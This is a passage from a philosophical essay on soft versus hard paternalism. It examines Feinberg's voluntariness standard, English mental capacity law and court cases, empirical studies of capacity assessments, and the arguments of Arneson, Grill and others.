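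These figures are invented, and many people would say that a shooting is far more than 10,000 times as bad as wearing a red jacket. If it is two million times as bad, *L* is 1,000 and ten thoughtless people are enough, and any real population of 10,000 walkers will include ten. Feinberg can therefore defend almost any law that prevents a grave harm at a trivial inconvenience, which covers most of the protective laws that people like. A hard paternalist would keep the same laws but would still disagree with Feinberg about burdensome restrictions, such as a ban on mountaineering, where the few climbers who had not thought about the danger could not outweigh the many who had.

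Feinberg may not be entitled to this arithmetic. He denied that any interference with a person's sovereignty is trivial, so he can't simply say that a jacket is a small thing to ask. The comparison with speed limits is also imperfect. A driver who breaks the limit may hit someone else, but a well-informed walker in a brown coat does not endanger the thoughtless walkers. Legislators restrict him only because a law with an exception for him would be harder to enforce. *Harm and Helmets* asks defenders of a policy to consider causal responsibility and any imbalance between restraint and protection, and the well-informed walker has grounds for complaint on both counts. He is not responsible for other people's thoughtlessness, and he may be one of 9,990 people whom the law restrains for the sake of ten. A soft paternalist could respond by requiring a minimum proportion of non-voluntary choosers,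 as she might require a minimum probability of impairment before stopping an individual. If she set it at 10%, the hunting law would be justified only if at least 1,000 of the 10,000 walkers were thoughtless.

The informed walker might also feel insulted that the state treats him as if he were careless. In *Paternalism at a Distance*, Turner (2024) argues that paternalism by the state is less objectionable in this respect than paternalism between individuals, because the state is more distant from the person. He argues that the state does not diminish a person's moral status by acting on a justified low opinion of his rational or volitional capacities, and does not show disrespect by failing to use detailed information about him. This seems right about the insult, since a friend who hid the walker's brown coat would be ignoring what she knew about him, whereas legislators know nothing about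 him. But it does not answer the walker's main complaint, which was that he has to wear red.

One way to test whether legislators are protecting only the thoughtless is to propose an exemption that is easy to get. Suppose that people may wear what they like if they sign a form at the edge of the woods stating that they know about the hunters and accept the risk. If wardens could run the scheme easily and careless people did not sign without reading, a soft paternalist would have to accept it, because she has no objection to an informed person wearing brown, but a hard paternalist could refuse. In practice the scheme might fail, since a warden can't see from across a valley who has signed. But a legislator who would reject it even if it worked perfectly is not relying on Feinberg's reason.

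### Cognitive bias as a defect of voluntariness

The proportion of non-voluntary choosers depends on what makes a choice non-voluntary. It could be very large if cognitive biases, which are systematic tendencies to judge or choose badly, make choices non-voluntary. Koepke (2013), in *Libertarian Paternalism and the Authority of the Autonomous Person*, reviews several biases that Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler rely on. People are too optimistic about their own plans, prefer the status quo even when it is bad for them, and act against their own interests because they are averse to losses. They also choose differently when someone describes the same options differently. Sunstein and Thaler propose that governments "nudge" people towards better choices without removing any options, a policy they call libertarian paternalism.

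Koepke considers whether soft paternalism could justify policies of this kind. To support the idea that it could, she draws on J. D. Trout, who argues that biases arise independently of the will and that people can hardly ever overcome them unaided. On his view, we should not regard actions influenced by biases as intentionally chosen. If so, a government that corrects for a bias is counteracting something that happened to the person rather than overruling her choice.

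Feinberg's conditions give this some support, since faulty reasoning and mistakes of fact are both on his list. A smoker who can recite the statistics on lung cancer but is sure that he will be one of the lucky ones has a false belief about his own risk. It would be odd to count a false belief that came from a misprinted leaflet but not one that came from optimism. Similarly, many employees stay out of a pension plan if they have to sign up for it but stay in if they have to take steps to leave, so it is hard to say that they have decided how much to save for old age.

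But everyone has these biases. If being biased were enough to make a choice non-voluntary, *p* would be 100%, as it would be if the standard were Feinberg's perfectly voluntary choice. Legislators could then ban smoking, mountaineering and motorcycles and still be soft paternalists. Koepke points out that Feinberg also requires a serious harm, such as death or grave injury, so Feinberg would not let the state interfere merely because someone had picked a poor insurance plan. This requirement limits what soft paternalists could do, but hard paternalists also interfere only to prevent harm, so it would not distinguish the two views.

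Koepke has another objection, based on Feinberg's distinction between irrational and unreasonable choices. If biases are as hard to detect as Trout believes, nobody can easily tell whether a man rides a motorcycle because he values speed more than we do or because he underestimates his chance of crashing. Asking him may not help, because biases also affect how people see their own actions. An official allowed to stop biased choices will therefore also stop some that are merely unreasonable, which Feinberg wanted to protect.

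A soft paternalist could try to avoid this by counting a bias only when it leads someone into an error by his own standards and he would choose differently without it. The smoker's optimism would then count if he would quit on realising that the odds apply to him, but not if he would keep smoking anyway. Feinberg could apply the same test to any mistake of fact.

The restriction works less well for biases that do not involve a false belief. Suppose a patient accepts an operation when her surgeon says that 90% of patients survive it, but refuses when he says that 10% die. Her answers are inconsistent, but neither is more obviously her own. If the surgeon treats her refusal as the biased answer, the most likely explanation is that he thinks she should have the operation. Loss aversion raises a similar problem. A man who turns down a favourable bet because he would hate losing more than he would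 enjoy winning may be making a mistake, or he may be right about how much he would mind losing.

A government can enrol people in a pension plan unless they opt out, or it can set no default and make them choose, which Sunstein and Thaler call mandated choice. Someone worried that employees had never really decided would have reason to prefer mandated choice. Koepke reports that Sunstein and Thaler usually prefer the default because it is more effective at steering people towards what is good for them. She objects that this puts people's well-being ahead of their will. The policy is much milder than a criminal ban, since employees can still opt out, but it is meant to improve their welfare, not to ensure that their choices are voluntary.

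Feinberg could answer Arneson's altered hunting case by saying that any bias makes a choice involuntary. The young adults in brown coats probably overestimate their chances of getting home unharmed, as young people who enjoy danger often do, so a soft paternalist could say that none of them chose the risk voluntarily. But she would then have to say the same about climbers, motorcyclists and almost everyone else who does something dangerous for fun.

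## Tests of mental capacity in law, and how people apply them

Unlike a legislator, a doctor whose patient refuses treatment can ask him how he reached his decision. In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* determines what she has to find out. Others may make the decision for him, in his best interests, if he lacks the capacity to make it, but not if he has that capacity, even if he will die as a result (a separate statute covers the detention of people with mental disorders). This is close to soft paternalism, and Parliament tried to keep judgments about the patient's good out of the test for capacity.

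Under section 3 of the Act, a person is unable to make a decision if he is unable to do any one of four things:

- understand the relevant information
- retain it
- use or weigh it in making the decision
- communicate the decision

The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way. Section 2 adds that the inability must result from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. Under section 1, everyone must assume that a person has capacity until someone establishes that he lacks it. Section 1(4) forbids treating him as unable to decide "merely because he makes an unwise decision".

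Capacity in this sense is narrower than Feinberg's voluntariness. The Roe who wrongly believes that drug X is harmless has capacity if he can follow the doctor's explanation, even if he stubbornly rejects it. The Act also makes it harder than Feinberg does to overrule people with strange wishes. John Doe had to overcome a presumption that nobody could voluntarily chop off his own hand, but under the Act doctors must show that their patient probably lacks capacity. If "probably" means more than 50%, the 29% chance of impairment in the invented drug X example would not be enough to overrule anyone.

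An odd choice also cannot establish the impairment that section 2 requires. Banner (2012), in *Unreasonable reasons*, warns that assessors need separate grounds for finding an impairment, because otherwise people could be judged to lack capacity just for having values that a clinician thought harmful. If nobody suspects an impairment, the patient's reasons may be, in words she quotes from an earlier judgment, "rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent". Psychiatric patients have less protection because they already have a diagnosis, which allows assessors to examine their reasons.

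### Using or weighing information

An assessor can check a patient's understanding and memory by explaining an operation, asking him to describe it in his own words, and asking again an hour later. It is much less clear how she should check whether he has used or weighed what she told him. Banner argues that, besides observing how his mind works, she has to judge whether the information affected his decision in the right way.

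Her example is a man standing at traffic lights. Someone tells him that a lorry is speeding down the road and ignoring the red lights. He understands this perfectly well, then steps out in front of the lorry. We would say he failed to use the information, because he did not respond to it as he ought to have.

As Banner notes, this assumes that the man wanted to stay alive. If he wanted to die, he used the information effectively. The "ought" therefore comes from his own aims, and it doesn't commit the observer to a view on whether his life is worth living. Banner says that her standard is weak. It requires reasonable relations between what the patient hears, what he believes and values, and what he decides, but it doesn't prescribe a decision.

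The courts have sometimes demanded more than this. Banner describes a 1995 case, before the Act, in which a chronically depressed woman was refusing to eat. She explained her reasons clearly and rigorously, and the judge took this as a sign of illness. Her "very self-awareness and acute self-analysis" made him doubt she had made a true choice. It is hard to see what she could have said to persuade him, since a muddled explanation would presumably have counted against her too.

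Banner thinks assessors judge patients' beliefs, emotions and values, and some of these judgments are easier to defend than others. One woman refused an emergency caesarean because she denied being pregnant. Another refused a hysterectomy because she wanted children and believed she had none, although she had two who were grown up. A court can find that these women were mistaken without deciding whether it is good to have children. A delusion does not always make a patient incompetent. A man with schizophrenia who believed he was a world-famous doctor refused to have a gangrenous limb amputated, and the court found him competent because the delusion had not affected that decision. Hass, in *Reasonableness in Capacity Law*, argues that judges still have no principled way to separate bizarre beliefs, which may be evidence of incapacity, from ordinary unreasonable ones.

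Emotions are harder to assess. Banner discusses a depressed patient who needs surgery for an ovarian tumour. She can talk about the options and knows that she will probably die without the operation, but she doesn't care whether she lives. Values are the hardest to assess. Banner concedes that there may be no standard that separates the values of someone with anorexia from unusual but legitimate ones, such as a religious commitment. An assessor breaks the rule in section 1(4) by finding that a patient cannot weigh information only because the patient values the wrong thing. Banner does not call for abandoning the test, but she wants clinicians to notice the standards they apply and to remember, for instance, that a treatment that is routine for them may terrify the patient.

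### A woman who refused dialysis

The hardest cases go to the Court of Protection, a specialist court that the Act created. In *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v C and V*, one of its judges, MacDonald (2015), had to decide whether a woman known as C had the capacity to refuse dialysis. By her own account and her family's, C had lived for her looks, men, expensive possessions and a life that, as she put it, "sparkles". In less than a year she had been treated for breast cancer, a long relationship had ended, and she had lost her business and her home. In September 2015 she went to a beach and took sixty paracetamol tablets with champagne.

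She survived, but her liver and kidneys were damaged and she needed dialysis three times a week. One of her consultants put the chance that her kidneys would recover at 85% to 95%, though he accepted that it was falling as the weeks passed. Without dialysis she was likely to die within five to ten days, but C refused it. She was exhausted and in pain, and she was afraid of needing dialysis for the rest of her life. She also did not want to be old or poor, and did not think she would ever get her sparkle back.

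The hospital accepted that C could understand and retain the information and communicate her decision, so the only dispute was whether she could "use or weigh" the information. One psychiatrist, Dr R, thought her "black and white" conviction that she would not recover had kept her from reaching "a balanced, nuanced, used and weighed position". Another, Professor P, said she could not consider alternative futures or put herself in her daughters' position. A third thought she had capacity, but his report did not explain how he reached that conclusion.

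Remarks like Professor P's about the daughters make critics suspicious. Plenty of people ignore the effect of their decisions on their children, and we usually call them selfish rather than incapable of deciding. Both daughters who gave evidence thought their mother had capacity.

The judge compared C's pessimism with what her doctors had told her. The psychiatrists who doubted her capacity believed that she was rejecting consistently good news, but her medical records showed that the news had been mixed. On 19 October a doctor told her only that there was a "possibility" she would get better, and the next day she dismissed her chances. On 2 November another doctor said that nobody could predict how long her recovery would take or how complete it would be, and she refused dialysis again the next day. Her pessimism on these occasions did not clearly show that she had failed to take in the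 facts.

At other times C accepted that she might recover. "I know that I could get better," she told the third psychiatrist, and added that she didn't want to. She told her daughters that if her kidneys improved and the hospital discharged her, she would throw herself under a train. The judge concluded that she had considered her prognosis and chosen to give it no weight, which is different from being unable to weigh it. A person who can use the relevant information may decide how much weight to give it.

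He found that the hospital had not proved its case and that C was entitled to refuse. He accepted that people could call her decision unwise and that her reasons might horrify many of them, but held that this was not evidence of incapacity. He quoted another judge's warning against allowing "the tail of welfare to wag the dog of capacity".

Feinberg doubted that the Roe who wants to be injured could convince a panel, but C convinced a judge when she asked for something at least as harmful. A hard paternalist could have agreed with all of the judge's findings and still ordered the dialysis, because C would probably have recovered. So whether doctors could sedate C and treat her by force depended on the difference between the two doctrines.

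MacDonald still called the case "finely balanced" and acknowledged disagreeing with two very experienced psychiatrists. The burden of proof may well have decided it. It probably also helped C that her choice was in character, although section 3 doesn't require this. The principles he set out have lasted. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *A capacity masterclass from MacDonald J*, he updated them in 2023, after a Supreme Court decision, in a case about a woman's arrangements for giving birth.

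### Values that judges treat as compulsions

Judges more often find that a person lacks capacity. *Applying decision-making capacity criteria in practice* (Kane, Ruck Keene and colleagues, 2021) examined 131 published judgments that gave reasons for a finding about capacity. In 95 of them (73%), the judge found that the person lacked capacity for the decisions at issue. One judge said a patient's compulsion to keep calories out of her body had become "the card that trumps all others".

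Kane and colleagues use this as an example of someone who is unable "to value or care", meaning that apathy, fear or a strong attachment keeps her from seriously considering some of her options. To illustrate someone who has this ability, they use a passage that matches the judgment about C. They say that lacking the ability is different from having values that the assessor doesn't share, but the two patients are superficially rather similar, because C's wish for a sparkling life also outweighed everything else.

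C differs from a patient whose fear of food never yields to anything, and the difference does not depend on whether thinness or glamour is worth dying for. On 29 September C refused dialysis, then agreed to it after her father and a friend talked with her. On 3 November she agreed to "give it a go" when a professor told her that her prognosis was good, but changed her mind again shortly afterwards. She could evidently take the other option seriously, and a patient whose fear never yields has not shown that she can. This only partly answers Banner, because Luther never yielded either.

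Judges seldom explicitly cite a person's ability to value or care as a reason. Kane and colleagues sorted 1,416 passages from the judgments into nine types of reason, and only 60, or 4%, concerned this ability. The share was higher in cases about eating disorders, at 11 of 40 passages. The most common type, at 41%, was the ability to "appreciate" information, which means applying it to oneself. For example, a woman may fail to appreciate her diagnosis because she has a delusion about where her tumour came from.

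These figures suggest that judges rarely find a person incapable because of her values, but the figures cover only the reasons that judges and expert witnesses gave. Values could also affect other types of reason. Of the passages about appreciation, 239 concerned a person's insight into her illness or her need for care. An old woman who says she can manage without carers may be wrong about how often she falls, or she may know and prefer falling at home to being safe somewhere else. If an assessor writes "lacks insight" in both cases, a reader can't tell whether he has found a mistake or a preference.

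Kane and colleagues also could not find an explicit connection to any of the four abilities in section 3 of the statute in 42% of the passages. In *Broad concepts and messy realities*, Kim, Kane and colleagues (2021) recommend that assessors use "understand" only for grasping information, and that they specify what a person is unable to do whenever they say she cannot "use or weigh" it. An assessor could still disapprove of a choice, but his claim would be easier to test. If he writes that a man with a learning disability can't imagine living in a new home, someone can take the man to see it and ask him again.

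### Patients who disagree with their doctors

Most capacity assessments never come before a judge. In *Capacity in vacuo*, Spencer, Wilson and colleagues (2017) audited assessments by a psychiatric team that advises other doctors at King's College Hospital in London. The team received 949 referrals over three separate months between 2011 and 2013, and assessed capacity in 72 of them. In exactly half of those assessments, the team found that the patient had capacity.

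The result depended heavily on whether the patient accepted what the staff proposed. The assessor found that 26 of the 32 patients who agreed had capacity (81%), compared with 10 of the 40 who did not agree (25%). After Spencer and colleagues allowed for who had carried out the assessment and how serious the consequences were, the odds of a finding of incapacity were still about 22 times higher for patients who did not agree. The odds were about 24 times higher when the consequences were more severe. Both estimates are very imprecise because there were so few patients, and the first could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 119.

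Spencer and colleagues say that clinicians seem to be using an outcome test in place of the one the law requires. But they think the pattern is largely to be expected from how patients reach the team. Doctors usually ask for a second opinion when someone who may have a mental disorder refuses treatment and is likely to come to serious harm. A completely fair assessor who saw only these patients would find many of them incapable.

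Two features of the audit make the figures still harder to interpret. First, the 40 patients who did not agree include some who could not express a choice, and a person who cannot communicate a decision lacks capacity under section 3 whatever anyone thinks of his treatment. Second, one of the examples of a severe risk was a patient with florid psychosis who refuses to go into a psychiatric hospital. His psychosis makes the refusal more dangerous, but it is also direct evidence that he may be unable to decide, so the measure of severity partly measures impairment.

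*Going home?*, an ethnographic study of patients with dementia leaving hospital, reports that the outcomes staff or relatives predicted did influence judgments of capacity. Patients who disagreed with the team were likely to be "deemed to lack capacity", while staff tended not to assess those who agreed. A confused patient who accepts a place in a care home may therefore never be assessed, while a clear-headed patient who wants to go home has to prove he has capacity. One nurse suggested that staff should assess every patient routinely, not only when they want to make a decision the patient won't like.

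Several of the psychiatrists interviewed for *Difficult Capacity Cases*, a study in three jurisdictions, said that they require more capacity for riskier decisions. In one case, an assessor found that a woman with anorexia and trouble swallowing lacked capacity to decide what to eat. A speech therapist then explained that certain foods were less likely to choke her than people had thought, and a psychiatrist found that she had capacity. The psychiatrist may simply have disagreed with the first assessor, but if the lower risk changed the result, it did so without any change in the woman's mind.

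Experiments can separate the effect of the risk from the effect of the patient better than audits can, because researchers can show clinicians the same conversation and vary the stakes. Spencer and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment by Scott Kim and others, who used video simulations of people discussing whether to take part in research. Clinicians' judgments of capacity varied with the risk, but this is not necessarily a mistake. Feinberg also required more voluntariness when the possible harm was greater. Of the 41 publications reviewed in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?* (Berens and Kim, 2022), 22 support a threshold that rises with the risk.

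### How people without training judge freedom and consent

Psychologists and philosophers have found similar effects in people who have no patient to protect. Phillips and Knobe (2009), in *Moral Judgments and Intuitions About Freedom*, asked people about a ship's captain who has to lighten his vessel in a storm and throws either his wife's cargo or his wife overboard. The storm puts him under the same pressure in both versions, but people were more willing to say it forced him to throw the cargo than to throw his wife.

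The experiment shows that moral opinions can affect a judgment that sounds purely factual, but it gives the collapse objection only limited support. According to the objection, people think that someone chooses less freely when she does something terrible to herself. In the experiment, people thought that the captain acted more freely when he did something terrible. The captain also harms another person, and people may deny that he was forced because they want to blame him, which they have no need to do in Roe's case.

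*Value Judgments and the True Self* (Newman, Bloom and Knobe, 2014) reports experiments in which people tended to think that a change for the better, but not one for the worse, reveals who someone really is. What they counted as better depended on their own values. When a man was attracted to other men but believed that this was wrong, liberals were more likely than conservatives to see the attraction as part of his true self. This suggests that officials who look for a patient's "true" self, as Ben-Moshe's standard requires, may mistake their own values for it.

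Other results suggest that people can tell an unwise choice from an invalid one. In *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022) asked about consent to sex, medical procedures and police searches. Participants were less likely to regard consent as valid if the person giving it lacked the capacity to make an autonomous decision. If she had the capacity but didn't use it, they generally still treated her consent as valid, even when her decision was irrational and out of character. This is very close to the principle in section 1(4). However, these results concern consent, and the hospital studies give most reason to worry about patients who refuse.

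### Biased assessors and a neutral test

Even if hospital assessors often find patients incapable simply because they refuse treatment, it would not follow that having capacity means agreeing with one's doctor. Accusing the assessors of bias assumes that some of these patients could use and weigh the information, and therefore that capacity is different from choosing wisely. A critic who thinks nobody can separate capacity from wise choice could reply that the assessors had no correct answer to miss. The audit can't settle whether she is right, because a neutral test applied badly could produce the same figures as a test with no content of its own.

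A more helpful question is whether evidence unrelated to the merits of a choice can correct an assessor's mistake. In C's case it could, since the medical records explained the pessimism that had looked like a symptom. The same is true of many patients whose beliefs or memory are in doubt. It is much less clear what evidence could correct a mistake about Lucy once she has accepted the facts about her illness. The legal test is largely neutral, but it has a gap roughly where Banner says there is one.

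Whether we should trust people to apply the test depends a great deal on bias. In the King's audit, 38 of the 72 assessments recorded nothing about any of the four abilities. Spencer and colleagues set a standard that also required assessors to justify the timing of the assessment or show how they had tried to help the patient decide. After training, two assessments met it in that month, and none did five months later. If C's psychiatrists had written only that she lacked capacity, the judge would have had far less to compare with what her doctors had told her. Someone could accept soft paternalism and still refuse to let a hospital practise it until staff record their reasons for overruling a patient.

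## What remains if the voluntariness test is not neutral

Better records would not settle a case like Lucy's, where only her values are in dispute. Suppose the critic is right about her and many other people, so that a test of voluntariness is partly a test of whether someone wants the right things. A soft paternalist who admits this could accept hard paternalism and say openly that she is protecting people from bad choices. She could instead stop asking how voluntary a choice is and leave every competent, uncoerced adult alone. Or she could keep asking, but treat the answer as one factor in deciding whether to protect someone, rather than letting it settle the matter.

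### Accepting hard paternalism openly

Arneson would accept hard paternalism even if the voluntariness test were perfectly neutral. He thinks the soft paternalist has to give voluntariness more moral weight than it deserves. "It is a mistake to make a fetish of voluntary choice," he writes. He sees choosing for oneself as a tool that often helps people get a good life, but "like any tool it should sometimes be tossed aside".

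Arneson thinks a life spent taking orders would be a bad life, whatever else it contained, but he rejects a right to autonomy that nothing can override. Any right covers trivial matters as well as serious ones, as my right to my property covers my spare shirt button. A right against paternalism would therefore rule out both a seat-belt law and a theocracy that dictates nearly every choice, though the seat-belt law takes away far less of a person's control over her life. The only reason to override the right is that same person's good, and sometimes a slight interference would do her enormous good. He calls it "fanaticism" to insist on the right even then.

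A soft paternalist might answer that the right is very strong but not absolute. She would then be accepting a cautious form of hard paternalism, because she would allow others, in rare cases, to stop a competent adult's voluntary choice for the adult's own good.

The strength of the argument depends on what a person's good is. Arneson admits that Feinberg's subjectivism makes an absolute right more plausible, because if a person's good is only the satisfaction of her desires, then "perhaps it is not such a big deal morally speaking". But he believes that people can be wrong about which lives are worth living, so "a hard coercive shove away from the bad" can sometimes improve anyone's life. The laws he has in mind are fairly modest. For example, a society might tolerate most recreational drugs but ban methamphetamine, because its benefits are so small compared with the misery it causes.

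He also thinks a ban on paternalism is unfair. People differ in how well they choose, largely because of genes and upbringing they did not pick. A perfectly prudent person gains nothing from a paternalistic law, except perhaps the time saved by not considering an option she would have rejected. Someone who chooses badly may gain a great deal over a lifetime. Soft paternalism protects him from choices that are not voluntary enough, but wherever that standard is set, the choices that meet it will tend to go worse for him than for her. He is also more likely to be badly off already.

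Suppose that a ban on a dangerous pleasure takes one unit of well-being from each of nine good choosers and saves one bad chooser from losing six. The ban does more harm than good, by nine to six. If we think that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, we might count the bad chooser's gain double, and then the ban's benefit outweighs its harm by twelve to nine. Arneson finds this kind of weighting attractive, and he describes opposition to paternalism as looking like "an ideology of the good choosers".

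Feinberg would object that the sum leaves out the nine people's right to choose, and Arneson grants that the argument belongs to the part of morality concerned with well-being. Another difficulty is that the good choosers usually write the laws, and they may ban only the risks that don't appeal to them.

### The duty not to waste one's life

Arneson's remaining argument starts from Tom, the Pouting Young Adult, who chooses suicide over a passing disappointment. Feinberg would have to allow this. Arneson wants to explain why allowing it seems wrong without claiming that Tom is confused or ill.

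Arneson's explanation is that being alive is normally a precious opportunity to do something worthwhile, and that everyone has a duty not to waste it. He borrows from J. David Velleman the idea that there is something in each of us "that we must live up to". Velleman, following Kant, identifies this with the dignity of a rational being, and holds that nobody may trade it for relief from pain. Arneson thinks this is much too strict on someone who is dying slowly and in agony and can do little more than a crossword. He thinks such a person has so little of the opportunity left that the duty has weakened or disappeared. On his account, the dying patient may end her life but Tom may not. Velleman condemns suicide in both cases, while Feinberg gives both people the same right to end their lives.

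A person can fulfil the duty by benefiting herself or others, so someone who ruins her health by nursing the sick has not failed in it. To isolate the paternalistic part of the duty, Arneson imagines Robinson Crusoe in Tom's position, alone on an island where his life could benefit nobody else. He thinks Crusoe would still have a duty not to throw his life away for a frivolous reason. He compares a person to a trustee, or to a sentry who may leave her post in extreme circumstances but not on a whim. Feinberg had thought such comparisons a poor model of human dignity.

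The duty is vague, as Arneson admits. Most lives clearly satisfy it, and only an egregious failure might justify coercion. Even if Crusoe has this duty, it doesn't follow that a passing ship's captain may enforce it. We have duties of gratitude that nobody may force us to perform, and the person to whom we owe a duty can usually release us from it. If Crusoe owes this duty only to himself, it isn't obvious why he can't release himself from it.

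In *Comments on Richard Arneson's "Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism"*, William Edmundson agrees that the proposal fits our intuitions about the invented cases, but argues that it requires an "ideal-regarding" concept of a person's interests, which he considers a drawback. Roughly, this means that something can be in a person's interest because it belongs to an ideal of a good life, even if she does not want it. Edmundson allows that the proposal may be worth accepting despite this drawback, but he thinks Feinberg saw the size of the drawback as itself a powerful case against paternalism.

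The woman who wants above all to count blades of grass on courthouse lawns illustrates a drawback of replacing Feinberg's theory of the good with Arneson's. On Feinberg's theory, an official who wonders whether she is living well can check his opinion against her desires. On Arneson's, he has to decide whether the counting is worthwhile, and if she does nothing for anyone else, he may well conclude that she is wasting her life. Arneson could reply that forcing her to stop would do more harm than good. That is probably true, but the reply makes her freedom depend on an official's estimate of what force would achieve.

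### Protecting preferences instead of choices

Not all hard paternalists need an ideal of this sort. Danny Scoccia, in *The right to autonomy and the justification of hard paternalism* (2013), distinguishes two accounts of what a right to autonomy protects. Feinberg's account is choice-based, while on a preference-based account the right protects what the person prefers, which may differ from what she is choosing at the moment. Scoccia imagines an Orthodox Jew who forces another to wait before eating until the second man's craving for non-kosher food has passed. If the second man would rather keep kosher, the first may have respected his autonomy by overruling his choice.

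According to Begon, Scoccia defends hard paternalism because he thinks only it can justify the plausible and desirable paternalist policies. A preference-based right leaves room for some of these policies without requiring officials to rank ways of life. Scoccia has also suggested that Feinberg's own notion of voluntariness amounts to successfully furthering one's values. Grill (2010), in *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons*, rejects this reading. If it were right, Feinberg would be telling us to promote people's values, by interfering or by holding back, whichever was more efficient, rather than to let them lead their own lives.

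Scoccia's suggestion seems wrong as an interpretation of Feinberg, who often insists that a person's life is hers to risk. It has some appeal as an alternative to Feinberg's view, but it would do little to help Lucy's doctors. Her preference for thinness is lasting, so a right that protects preferences would protect hers unless her doctors could show that it conflicted with something she preferred more.

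### Retreating to hard antipaternalism

A soft paternalist who distrusts officials' views of the good may prefer to reject both soft and hard paternalism. Wall (2009) argues in *Self-ownership and paternalism* that libertarians have a special reason to do so. As Begon reports the argument, libertarians believe in full self-ownership, which gives each person the most extensive set of stringent rights over herself that is compatible with everyone else having the same. These rights are more extensive if nobody may interfere even with her less voluntary choices, so libertarians who reject hard paternalism must reject soft paternalism too.

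The argument succeeds only if we should aim to have as many rights as possible. Feinberg instead wanted to protect choices that are really the person's own, and he can say that a right to drink poison by mistake adds nothing worth having. A libertarian could also point out that owners may give permission. Most of us would permit a stranger to grab us if we were about to step onto a bridge we didn't know was broken. But hardly anyone has given this permission, so the stranger would have to presume it, and his best evidence would be that we didn't know the bridge was broken. The libertarian's theory would then still depend on voluntariness, through its account of when permission can be presumed.

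Arneson thinks the comparison between a person and a sovereign nation favours the hard antipaternalist, and he calls Feinberg's version "personal sovereignty lite". But the comparison supports hard antipaternalism less than it seems to. Suppose a Mexican ship is heading into a minefield that only an American captain knows about, and the radios have failed. If he blocks its way until someone can explain, few Mexicans will feel that he has violated their sovereignty. We respect a nation's foolish policy partly because the nation adopted it after hearing the objections, whereas nobody has yet told the ship's crew about the mines.

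Hard antipaternalists may also have practical motives. Begon mentions Douglas Husak's point that punishing people for harming themselves can be worse for them than the harm. This is a good reason not to punish people for using drugs, but it doesn't apply to a bystander who takes hold of someone's arm.

The drawback of retreating to hard antipaternalism is that people will suffer harms they did not understand. A hard antipaternalist can try to warn the misinformed Roe and the man on Mill's bridge, but if Roe doesn't believe her, or there is no time to shout to the other man, she has to let them go ahead. It is hard to see what either gains from being left alone, since neither is pursuing a plan of life that includes the harm.

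The retreat does not get rid of the disputed test either. Grill observes that even a hard antipaternalist has to make exceptions for infants and for people at gunpoint. She therefore differs from Feinberg only in degree, and there is "no remotely reasonable" position at the far end, where no exceptions are allowed. Lucy's doctors would argue that she is not competent instead of arguing that her choice is not voluntary enough. English assessors already have this kind of dispute about capacity. A very low standard of competence would leave fewer such disputes but would also abandon more people who are badly confused.

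### Turning the switch into a scale

Soft paternalists could also keep the notion of voluntariness intact and change how they use it. Grill says that, on Feinberg's view, a sufficiently voluntary choice "invalidates" any reason based on the chooser's own good. The reason then doesn't count at all, even as a tie-breaker, rather than being outweighed by her liberty. Below the required level of voluntariness, the same reason counts in full.

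Grill objects that such a switch produces peculiar jumps. Let *G* be the strength of the reason to protect someone's good and *F* the strength of the reason to leave her free. If the switch is at *t*, the case for stopping her is *G* − *F* while her voluntariness *v* is below *t*, and −*F* once *v* reaches *t*. A little more information, or slightly clearer thinking, can therefore turn an overwhelming case for stopping her into a strong case against it.

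Grill recommends that antipaternalists let the influence of *G* fade as *v* rises. In the simplest version, with *v* running from 0 to 1, the case for stopping her becomes

(1 − *v*)*G* − *F*.

If *G* is 10, *F* is 2 and the switch is at 0.8, the two rules give these results, where a positive figure favours stopping her:

| Voluntariness | Switch | Gradual weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | +8 | +3 |
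| 0.79 | +8 | +0.1 |
| 0.81 | −2 | −0.1 |
| 1.00 | −2 | −2 |

The rules stop the same people here, but they differ in how much is at stake near the line. Under Feinberg's rule, it matters enormously exactly where we draw it. Grill does not object to thresholds in general. For example, we walk over a bridge if it is safe enough and otherwise take a long detour. Near that threshold, the two options are about equally sensible, so it hardly matters exactly where we draw the line.

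The gradual rule also explains why a graver harm requires a more voluntary choice, a requirement that Feinberg had to add separately. The case for stopping someone reaches zero when *v* is 1 − *F*/*G*, which is 0.8 when *G* is 10 and 0.98 when *G* is 100.

Replacing the switch with the gradual rule is useful if the voluntariness test is not quite neutral. Suppose an assessor dislikes a woman's values and marks her choice down from 0.81 to 0.79. He will wrongly stop her under either rule. Under the switch, he thinks he has an overwhelming reason to act, but under the gradual rule he can at least see that the case is close, which gives him a reason to look for something milder than force, such as another conversation the next day.

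Grill would rather give up antipaternalism than repair it. In one of his cases, a woman is about to attempt, fully voluntarily, a spectacular stunt that endangers her and, slightly, a passer-by. If her liberty counts for 10, the risk to the passer-by for 8 and the risk to herself for 3, the two risks together outweigh her liberty. But Feinberg would have to disregard the risk to herself and let her go ahead. Grill thinks this is the wrong answer, especially since she may agree with us about how much her own health matters and disagree only about the passer-by. Gradual weighting doesn't help, because the risk to herself still counts for nothing when her choice is fully voluntary.

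The stuntwoman can fairly reply that Grill would let her perform if she wore better padding, so that only the passer-by was in danger. He is stopping her because of a risk to her that she has accepted. Someone who already believes that her own safety is a reason to overrule her will find his verdict obvious, but the dispute is about whether it is such a reason.

Grill's argument about teenagers is harder to answer. A fourteen-year-old's liberty matters, and we weigh it against her good, sometimes letting her make her own mistakes and sometimes not. Nobody thinks her good stops counting whenever her liberty is at stake. Grill asks why, if weighing is the right way to respect her, we should need a completely different method for an adult who chooses somewhat better.

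### Why overruling a voluntary choice is worse

Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, offers an account of what is special about overruling a voluntary choice. He thinks paternalism is wrong because one person substitutes her judgement for another's, and that it is more wrong the more of the other's agency she takes over. His example is a recovered alcoholic who doesn't want her adult son to drink. If he has already decided not to drink, she might hide a hard-drinking friend's invitation to a bar, which interferes only with his power to carry out his decision. If she lies to him about how dangerous alcohol is, she interferes with his power to decide which ends to pursue. If she arranges his life so that he never comes to see drinking as an option, she interferes with his power to recognise an end as worth considering.

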